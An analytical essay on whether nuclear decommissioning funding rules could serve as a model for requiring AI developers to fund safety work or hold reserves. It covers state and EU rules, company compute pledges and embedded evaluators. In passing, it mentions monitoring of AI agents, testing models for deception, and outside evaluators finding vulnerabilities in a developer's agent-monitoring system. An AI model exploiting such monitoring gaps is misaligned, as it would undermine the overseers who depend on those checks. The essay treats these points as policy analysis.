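Money saved for taking a reactor apart should not pay for repairing it, but the two kinds of spending can be hard to separate at a plant that is moving from decommissioning to restart. After Holtec decided to restart Palisades, it continued to withdraw money from the plant's decommissioning fund. It told the NRC that the withdrawals reimbursed it for earlier decommissioning work and gave the agency the dates and amounts.

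In December 2023, three citizen groups asked for a hearing, arguing that Holtec had used the fund to keep the plant ready for a restart. The commissioners refused the hearing and sent the complaint to the NRC's enforcement process, according to the Federal Register. A year and a half later, Michigan Public (2025) reported the draft decision, in which NRC staff found some mistakes in Holtec's spending but none connected with the restart.

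The NRC also opened a separate account for its staff's work on the restart. Nuehring praised this as good practice and suggested doing the same at the other two plants. The account should help keep the agency's restart work from being billed as decommissioning, but it does not track what Holtec spends. Crowe found no rule or guidance that requires an owner to explain its withdrawals once it has switched from decommissioning to restarting, and suggested requiring notice of each withdrawal.

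When Palisades returned to operating status in August 2025, Holtec was due to give up the exemption that let it spend the plant's decommissioning fund on spent fuel. A successful restart would also give a reactor's fund more years to grow. This would help most at Three Mile Island 1, whose fund covers only 71% of the estimated cost of decommissioning.

A failed restart would make it harder for the owner to make up a shortfall. The decommissioning fund might be untouched, but the owner would have large new debts, including a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion at Palisades.

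### Whether any clean-up has failed for lack of money

Leeds claimed that no reactor owner had ever failed to finish decommissioning for lack of funds, and this still appears to be true. By 2022, owners had finished decommissioning 17 reactors, 14 of them commercial.

But costs often rose. Decommissioning Haddam Neck cost about $1.09 billion in 2020 dollars, more than twice the formula minimum. At Humboldt Bay, a tiny reactor in California, the owner had planned to leave the buried concrete structure around the reactor in place, but then found contamination and had to dig it out. That work alone cost about $216 million. Scott State, the head of NorthStar, told USA Today (2019) that all of the early projects had gone over budget. He had an interest in saying so, since his company was offering to do the work instead, but Bah's figures broadly support him. Bah compares the final cost with the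 formula minimum for five reactors, and only Trojan cost less than the minimum.

The citizen groups say that electricity customers paid for the increases. That is consistent with the reactors' ownership, since all five belonged to utilities that could ask customers for more money.

Dismantling companies have finished two clean-ups, which are a better test of whether a fund is enough on its own. EnergySolutions completed the physical work at La Crosse in 2019 and at Zion in 2020. At the end of 2020, Zion's fund was down to $3.2 million, just enough for the $3 million of work left. Both sites were transferred only temporarily, however, so their former owners expected to get them back and had good reason to supervise the work. No company has yet finished cleaning up a large plant that it bought outright.

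No one has finished cleaning up a merchant plant either. Kewaunee was the first to close, in 2013, and none of those closed so far is due to be finished before 2029. Some may take much longer, because an owner that is short of money can put its reactor into storage and wait. A reactor in storage does not count as a failure until the 60 years allowed for decommissioning have passed, so if a merchant owner closed its plant in 2019 without enough money, the failure might not appear in the NRC's record until 2079.

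## Duties on AI developers to fund safety work, in force and proposed

A reactor owner must hold money for a clean-up that may be decades away. A government could place two similar duties on an AI developer. One is to spend a certain amount each year on safety work, meaning research, testing and monitoring to keep its systems from causing serious harm. The other is to hold money for a future cost, most obviously the damage those systems might do.

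A decommissioning fund is money held for a future cost. The funding reports do not cover what an owner spends each year on running its reactor safely. The debate about funding AI safety has mostly concerned yearly spending, so a comparison with decommissioning can easily confuse the two kinds of funding.

### What the current texts require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to show that they comply. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also use other methods. The European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

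The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". It comes closer to a funding duty than anything in the American laws. A signatory's management must oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing these risks. The resources must include staff, money, information and computing power, in amounts appropriate to the risk.

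The code gives no figure for "appropriate". The NRC's "reasonable assurance" is also vague, but it comes with a minimum amount. Under the code, a regulator who thought a company's safety team was too small would have to make the case without a minimum to cite.

California's SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report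 serious safety incidents. Neither law requires them to spend a set amount on safety or to report what they spend.

New York requires a disclosure statement every two years, the same interval as the NRC's funding reports. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. It must also contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the law, which is part of the state's financial regulator. The office might be able to ask developers to report their safety spending under that clause, though a developer could argue that the legislature meant something narrower.

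The only payment New York requires from every large developer is a share of the office's running costs, which funds regulation, not safety work at the company.

A spending figure could also become binding if a company put it in its own framework. If a developer committed there to using 10% of its computing power for safety research but used only 4%, it would violate its framework, and New York could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But companies don't have to include a figure, and the penalty is a reason not to. A company that included one could later change it, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

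The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, an average of more than $1 million every half hour. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes the spending figures from the company's registration statement.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would replace differing state rules with national standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements from the sponsors' summary, and they do not include a level of safety spending. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had yet reached the House floor.

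Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

| Text | Minimum for safety | Measured against | Report | Check | Consequence |
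|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary) | No figure, only "appropriate" resources | The model's risks | Safety framework, sent to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office can request information | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | None | – | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Protection for whistleblowers, but no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
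| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | None | – | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | A state office receives the filings, but no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None in the listed requirements | – | Risk frameworks, model cards, incident reports | Independent audits | Not yet law |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None | – | Results go to a board committee | Independent auditors | A commitment by the companies, not a law |

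The last column can be misleading, because a company could comply fully with the California and New York laws while spending very little on safety. It risks a penalty if it fails to file a required report, makes a misleading statement or doesn't follow its own safety framework, but that framework may promise very little.

### What developers have promised and reported

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the best-known promise of a specific amount. In July 2023 it pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on aligning superintelligent AI, that is, making sure that systems much more capable than people do what people intend. It set up a team called Superalignment for this work.

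The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%.

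Outsiders had no good way to check this at the time. OpenAI had not said how much computing power it had secured, so they could not calculate 20% of it, and the company published no regular account of how much the team received.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not of what it would have later. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, as Anthropic's spending on it did in the year to mid-2026, a fixed amount that began as 20% of the total would fall to 5% after one year and little more than 1% after two. The yearly adjustment to the NRC's minimum guards against the same kind of erosion.

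Anthropic has since estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to let independent evaluators monitor key measures like this one from inside the company.

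This is more than the state laws require, but the figure covers only a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels for what each computing job was for. In its registration statement, Anthropic said that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor would therefore have little to check the 6% against, whereas an auditor of a reactor owner's fund could get a statement from its trustee.

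The 6% is also a share of research computing only, and Anthropic uses much of its capacity to serve customers. Outside estimates put research at about 60% of its computing spending in 2025. Its own accounts show that at least 73% went to uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes free users and internal use. If research took between 60% and 73%, safety work took around 4% of all computing.

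### The call for a third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include several of the field's most prominent researchers.

They argued that training bigger models often improves capabilities but is not enough to solve the main safety problems, which need direct work. Few people were doing that work, and by the estimates they cited, only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time, but they thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

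That is a good argument for spending more, but it would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The paper describes the amount as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, so the figure reflects a judgment about how important safety is. The paper does not list the necessary research and add up its cost, as the NRC's contractor did for decommissioning.

Unlike the flat $100 million that the NRC first proposed for reactors, a percentage has the advantage of growing with the company, so nobody has to update it.

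Spending a third of its research budget on safety would be a very large change for Anthropic. If research took 60% to 73% of its computing bill in the second quarter of 2026, a third of that research computing would cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion for the quarter, compared with $200 million to $240 million at the 6% rate. These figures cover only computing, while the proposal covers whole research budgets, including salaries. Anthropic may also devote a larger share of its staff's time than of its computing to safety.

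The proposal also counts a wide range of work as safety, including making models robust, understanding how they work inside, testing them for dangerous capabilities and reducing bias. Some of this work also makes a product better. A model that behaves reliably in new situations is safer and easier to sell, and a company that had to reach a third would have a strong incentive to count such work as safety.

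### A minimum share of computing power

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, tries to deal with this labelling problem. The group, which forecasts AI development, doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects would mix the two and the company knows far more about them than the regulator.

Its solution is to make companies publish the work. A developer would have to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety research and publish the results and nearly all of the code. It could also donate the computing power to outside safety organisations. A company that tried to pass off capabilities research as safety work would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could use. Auditors with extensive access to the company would mainly have to check that it had published everything, which is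 much easier than judging what each project was for.

The drawback is that companies might leave their best models and methods out of the published research to keep them secret, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as any that reveals how a model is built, and ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

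These percentages are shares of all computing power, so they can't be compared directly with the call for a third of research budgets. The AI Futures Project would combine the 25% for safety with a rule that 70% go to serving outside customers, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. Safety would then get five-sixths of all research computing. The package is mainly meant to slow AI development. The 5% starting point for safety is only slightly above Anthropic's estimated 4%.

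Gan built a mathematical model of such minimums. In its starting scenario, a developer gives 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of very rapid progress. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's example.

| Policy | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
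| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| High share early, then lower | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |

Both alternatives take computing power from customers and reduce services by the same total amount. Early safety work does more good in the model because the knowledge it produces reduces every later risk. A law requiring the same percentage every year would miss this benefit.

The probabilities deserve little weight because they follow from assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research reduces that danger. Gan describes them as a conditional scenario. A more useful result is that a regulator may not need to know in advance how productive safety research will be, provided that safety work does not also speed up capabilities research. In that case, a fixed rule chosen without this knowledge came within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule tested. When safety work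 did speed up capabilities research, the fixed rule could miss by 5.9 points. This suggests that the overlap between safety and capabilities research matters for setting the minimum as well as for auditing it.

In Gan's model, it is better to take the computing power from customers if they could quickly use the capacity freed when capabilities research is finished. Otherwise, some should also come from capabilities research. Which is better depends on how much computing power already goes to research, and at Anthropic's 2026 level, it is better to cut research.

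### Money held against later harm

A developer could meet any of these minimums and still be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster caused by one of its systems. Bengio and colleagues want governments to hold developers legally responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. That would encourage developers to be careful, but it would not ensure that they had the money to pay for the harm.

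New York's law does not require large AI developers to carry insurance or set money aside for a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue counts as a large developer, and paying for even the smallest property loss in the definition would take about two years of its revenue. Penalties under the law go to the state, and the law gives victims no new right to sue.

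Nuclear power covers accidents through a system separate from decommissioning funding. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Owners would pay most of this money only after an accident, so the arrangement is more like a parent company guarantee than a trust fund.

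Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) bases its proposal for AI on nuclear accident liability rather than decommissioning. Trout would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophic losses up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and require them to insure against this. He expects insurers to monitor developers and press for better precautions, as they have with reactors. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has also argued for compulsory insurance, and would let courts award extra damages after a smaller accident to reflect a much larger one that could easily have happened and that nobody could have paid for.

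A shared pool would be harder to build for AI because there are so few leading developers. Five companies would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear total. That is less than Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter, so the sum is not absurd. But a serious AI disaster could lead governments to restrict the whole industry, and the companies' revenue might collapse just when the pool needed their money. For much the same reason, the NRC limits how much of a merchant owner's trust fund can be invested in nuclear companies.

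Surety bonds or cash reserves would rely less on a developer's future revenue. A reserve would most resemble a decommissioning fund, and an outside trustee could protect it from the company's creditors. It would also be the most expensive option, since the money would go unspent unless something went wrong, whereas a reactor owner knows that it will eventually spend its fund. A bond would tie up less cash, but its issuer would have to price the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

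No amount of money helps after the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer for such risks and charge each developer a yearly fee based on experts' estimates of the risk it creates. The government would spend the fees on safety research, and taxpayers would cover most of the damage if that research failed.

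## Applying formula-based funding reports to AI safety

A government that wanted to copy the NRC's funding reports would first have to decide what the reports should cover. It could require AI developers to spend a minimum amount on safety work each year. It could also require them to hold a reserve for later costs, such as securing or retiring old models, responding to an incident, or continuing safety work if the developer fails. Some parts of the NRC's system suit one of these requirements much better than the other.

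| Part of the NRC's system | Yearly safety minimum | Reserve for later costs |
|---|---|---|
| Defined end state | None while the company keeps building models | Clear for a few tasks, such as deleting a model |
| Reference cost study | Possible for listed tasks, but not for "enough" safety | Possible for the same few tasks |
| Public price indices | Unnecessary if the minimum is a percentage | Useful for wages, less so for computing |
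| Money beyond the owner's control | Does not apply, because the company spends the money that year | Transfers well |
| Dated report | Transfers, but two years is too long an interval | Transfers, with the same problem |
| Outside check | Hard, because somebody must judge what counts as safety | Easy for the balance, harder for the required amount |
| Deadline to correct | Late spending may come after the harm | Transfers well |

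### What the money would pay for

The NRC's contractor could price decommissioning because the job ends at a known point. Safety work at an AI developer has no such end, because each new model needs new tests and may need protections that nobody has invented yet.

A contractor could still price particular tasks. For example, some figures on how Anthropic monitors its AI agents are public. In August 2026 an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. A contractor could use such figures to estimate the cost of monitoring a given number of agents, much as the NRC's laboratory prices a list of radioactive waste. But the estimate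 would cover only what Anthropic does now, and it is hard to say whether reviewing 50 transcripts a week is enough.

Gan's economic model at least connects an amount of safety work to an amount of risk. Gan finds that if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, a programme of early safety work paid for by reducing customer services would lower it to 14%. This doesn't provide a target either, because a regulator would surely not decide that a company had done enough while the chance of catastrophe was still 14%.

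A reserve is easier to define, at least in part. If a developer closed, somebody would have to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) until a court or a buyer decided what to do with them, or else delete every copy. A contractor could price secure storage, a small security team and an audit of the deletion. This works only for models that the developer has kept to itself, because no amount of money can retire a model once a company has published its weights or thieves have copied them.

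An outside trustee could hold the reserve, or a surety bond could back it, as with a reactor. The NRC's 2% growth credit would be much harder to justify. A reactor owner can count on growth because its reactor has an expected closing date, often decades away. An AI developer has no closing date and could fail next year, so its reserve would have to cover the full cost from the start. Like a merchant reactor owner, an AI developer has no regulator that can make its customers pay more after it closes.

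### Keeping up with the industry

The NRC's formula assumes that the job stays the same while prices rise. The AI industry's size changes much faster than prices do. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

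If a regulator had set Anthropic's safety minimum in 2023 at 5% of that year's spending and then fixed it in dollars, the minimum would be about $22 million. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in less than five hours. Adjusting the minimum for wages or electricity prices would have added a few million dollars at most.

A percentage avoids this problem, but it makes the minimum grow whether or not there is more useful work to pay for. Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A safety team that had to quadruple its budget every year might run out of good projects or qualified people.

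The NRC's timetable is also too slow for growth at this rate. If a company's spending quadrupled every year, it would rise sixteenfold between two reports filed two years apart. The balances in the NRC's 2025 summary were 13 months old when it was published, long enough for such a company's spending to more than quadruple. Quarterly reports would fit better, and companies listed on US stock markets generally have to prepare quarterly accounts anyway.

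Deadlines for correcting a shortfall would have to be shorter as well. A reactor owner that makes a deposit two years late usually does little harm if the plant is still running. An AI developer that neglects its safety tests for two years may release several models in that time, and paying for the tests afterwards won't undo any harm those models have done. Instead of setting a deadline, a regulator could forbid the developer to start a training run larger than its last one until it had corrected the shortfall. That would give the developer a strong reason to act quickly and would limit the harm from any delay.

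### An invented example

Suppose a law requires every developer to spend on safety at least 10% of what it spends on training models. Alder, a hypothetical developer, spends $1 billion a year on training, so it must spend at least $100 million on safety. It spends only $40 million on work that almost everyone would call safety, such as testing its models for dangerous capabilities, so it falls $60 million short.

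Alder's accountants then go through the engineering budget.

| Spending ($ million) | First count | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 40 |
| Reliability testing for business customers | 0 | 25 |
| General computer security | 0 | 20 |
| Filters that keep the chatbot polite | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 100 |

Alder now meets the minimum without changing anything it does, and it may not have lied. Robustness work makes answers more reliable, which customers pay for, but Bengio and colleagues also count it as safety research. General computer security keeps out fraudsters and also makes model weights harder to steal.

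The company could get the same result by reducing the base. If it reclassified $600 million of its training as product maintenance, its training spending would fall to $400 million and its minimum to $40 million, which it already spends on safety. It could also combine the two methods by moving $300 million out of training and relabelling $30 million of engineering as safety. The minimum and the safety budget would then both be $70 million, and an outsider might find two modest changes harder to spot than one large one.

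A reactor owner has much less room for this, because the formula uses facts such as the reactor's thermal power, which the NRC has approved. But reactor owners still counted money for spent fuel and site restoration towards decommissioning, and the boundary between AI safety and ordinary engineering is far less clear than the boundary between decommissioning and those other costs.

A different base would change who has to pay. The percentages below all give Alder the same minimum, but the minimums for two other invented companies vary widely. Birch is a start-up that trains models on the same scale as Alder but has few customers. Cedar is an older company that trains less and sells more. The staff minimum assumes that each person costs $500,000 a year.

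| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spending ($ million) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Revenue ($ million) | 2,500 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Technical staff | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Minimum at 10% of training spending ($ million) | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Minimum at 4% of revenue ($ million) | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Minimum at 20% of technical staff ($ million) | 100 | 20 | 300 |

Revenue is probably the hardest of the three to manipulate, because auditors already check it. But a minimum based on revenue almost exempts Birch, whose models may be as dangerous as Alder's. The main duties in California's and New York's laws have a similar gap because they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

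A regulator could check a staff count against the payroll, but headcount is becoming a poor measure of how much work a company does. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If Cedar replaced half its engineers with AI agents, its minimum would fall from $300 million to $150 million, even though its research might speed up.

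Training spending is the base that follows the risk most closely, and it treats Alder and Birch alike, but it is also the easiest to reclassify. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool", which the company can direct to research, customers or internal use. According to research Gan cites, cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so a regulator could compare a developer's figures with its cloud provider's. The provider would find it harder to tell whether a training job was for safety.

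Another option is to measure computing power instead of money. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the company also noted that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model, so the share of computing used for safety does not measure the whole safety effort. If $30 million of Alder's $40 million went on salaries, a minimum measured in computing would count only the other $10 million. Alder would have a reason to favour experiments that use a lot of chips over work that mostly needs careful people.

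Alder's reserve would raise different problems, because a contractor could price only the smallest part, retiring its models safely, with some confidence and would mostly be guessing at the rest. Suppose that retiring the models would cost $30 million, with $20 million for 20 people over two years and $10 million for storage and an audit. An engineer could argue sensibly about each of those items. Continuing Alder's $40 million-a-year safety programme for three years after a failure would add $120 million, but the three years are arbitrary. The cost of responding to an incident is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the incident.

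### How researchers count safety work

Researchers who try to measure safety work from outside the companies face the same labelling problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used earlier research agendas and expert advice to sort the field into 11 categories, then looked for papers from three leading developers. A paper qualified if the company had published it on its website or employed the first author. This method misses unpublished research and anything a company shares in another form, which could include much of its everyday testing. According to the study, the same research can also make a system both safer and more capable.

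*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers many more papers, 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among other things, it examines whether abstracts describe harm to people in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Two papers about the same harm can therefore be classified differently because they use different words. Machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, and conferences on ethics and society only 2.5%, so a different mix of conferences might suggest a different amount of safety research.

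Anyone can count a company's published papers, which makes them easier to verify than its internal budget. But the count is a poor measure of what the work cost, and a company that had to publish a minimum number could split one project into five papers.

A regulator would probably do better with a closed list of activities that count as safety spending, even if the list left out some genuine safety work. It might include tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of AI agents and research into whether models have hidden goals, but exclude general security, product reliability and politeness filters. Alder's relabelling would then fail, because all $60 million falls under the exclusions. But a company would also get no credit for making its weights harder to steal, which might be the most useful thing it could do that year.

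The list would also need frequent revision. The NRC's list of radioactive waste could stay almost the same for decades because the large reactors it covers have not changed much. A list of AI safety work written in 2023 would probably have included little about monitoring agents.

### What evaluators inside the companies can check

Somebody would have to check these reports, and a few outside organisations now have access that a regulator might want. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident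 examiners in the largest banks.

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they evaluate.

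OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. It had used outside testers since GPT-4, but mainly to examine its models. For GPT-5, they examined, for example, deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods. Evaluators with those skills might not know how to audit a budget.

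*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside Anthropic in this period, shows how much such evaluators can see and where their access may stop. It examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews. They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site.

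Either training or headcount could serve as the base for a safety minimum, so METR has already seen some of the information an auditor would need. Bot Mutiny's list does not include payroll records, invoices or accounting ledgers.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which would have tested the company's own 6% estimate for safety work. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny does not report why. Anthropic could withdraw the part of the assessment that mattered most for a safety minimum, but an owner cannot withhold a trustee's statement when the NRC asks to see it.

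Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. A spending report might need fewer redactions, since a yearly total reveals less about a company's methods than its research data does. A breakdown by project would be more sensitive, but an evaluator would need one to spot relabelling.

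METR took no payment for this work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR deserves credit for publishing all this, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not depend on a company's goodwill for future access.

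METR has also tried a format that resembles a funding report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically. Each company shared its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI, then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. A regulator could add spending to such a report without inventing a new procedure.

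Auditing a budget would require better evidence than interviews. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and conversations with key employees. Such evidence can work well for explaining a technical decision, but a budget auditor would want to check what employees say against payroll records, supplier contracts and cloud invoices.

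Accountants and technical evaluators would have to work together. An accountant could confirm that Alder spent $25 million on reliability testing but could not judge whether the tests made its models safer. A technical evaluator could examine a random sample of projects and judge whether each was labeled correctly. The NRC has had trouble with a similar division of work between inspectors and financial analysts at closed reactors.

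The companies have not settled these arrangements, so a government could still influence them. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. The planned work includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators. Those standards could include access to financial records from the beginning.

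A reserve would be much easier to check. The evaluator could ask the trustee for a statement of the balance, as NRC staff did on their visits to reactor owners, and would need technical help only to judge whether the required amount was reasonable.

Even a perfect audit of spending would not show whether the work was any good. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI would presumably count the money spent on such a system as safety spending, and a funding report would include the full amount despite the vulnerabilities.

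### Whether a crude minimum would help

The nuclear record offers some support for setting a minimum even when the figure is crude. The formula made reactor owners plan decades ahead and let the NRC compare a strong fund like Ginna's with a weak one like Beaver Valley's. In 2009 it also gave the NRC a reason to call the owners of 27 reactors and ask for plans, even though the formula was probably too low for many of those reactors.

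AI developers have no comparable reporting requirement. If OpenAI had had to report each quarter how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, and how much of that the Superalignment team had used, the public might have learned of a gap within months, rather than after the team's leaders resigned.

Meeting a minimum for AI safety spending would prove little about whether a developer's models are safe. A reactor owner that holds the formula amount probably has most of the money it needs for decommissioning, which is a known job. Nobody knows how much spending on AI safety is enough, so a developer could spend 10%, 20% or 30% on it and still release a dangerous model. Customers and politicians might nevertheless treat meeting the minimum as proof of safety, and the company would have an interest in encouraging them to do so.

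Companies might also start to treat the minimum as the normal amount to spend. If Alder already spent $140 million on safety and the law required $100 million, its finance department might well question the need for the other $40 million.

The nuclear evidence on this is mixed. Only four of the 94 required amounts in the 2025 reports came from site-specific estimates, although nearly all owners reportedly have such an estimate. Exelon dropped its own estimates when they produced shortfalls. Many companies seem content to report the official figure when it is lower than their own.

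On the other hand, the industry's funds hold 147% of the total requirement, so the minimum has not stopped them from growing well beyond it. But most of that growth came from investment returns, and the rules make it hard for owners to take the money back out. Yearly safety spending earns no returns, so an AI developer would exceed the minimum only by choosing to spend more. The owners' cost estimates are therefore probably a better guide to how AI developers would behave than their fund balances.

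A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing every company's actual spending instead of a list of who passed. Customers, recruits and journalists could then see Alder's extra $40 million. The regulator could also hold each company to the higher of the formula amount and the company's own estimate, as the NRC does, but a company might then choose not to make an estimate. Reactor owners face the same incentive, which may be one reason so few of them submit an estimate.

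The reserve could start sooner if it covered only tasks with a clear end, such as securing and deleting the models of a company that closes. For yearly spending, it would make sense to begin with reports alone. A government could publish a closed list of activities, collect quarterly figures from every large developer for a year or two, let auditors test them, and only then choose a percentage. The NRC, by contrast, set its minimum about a decade before it required regular reports.
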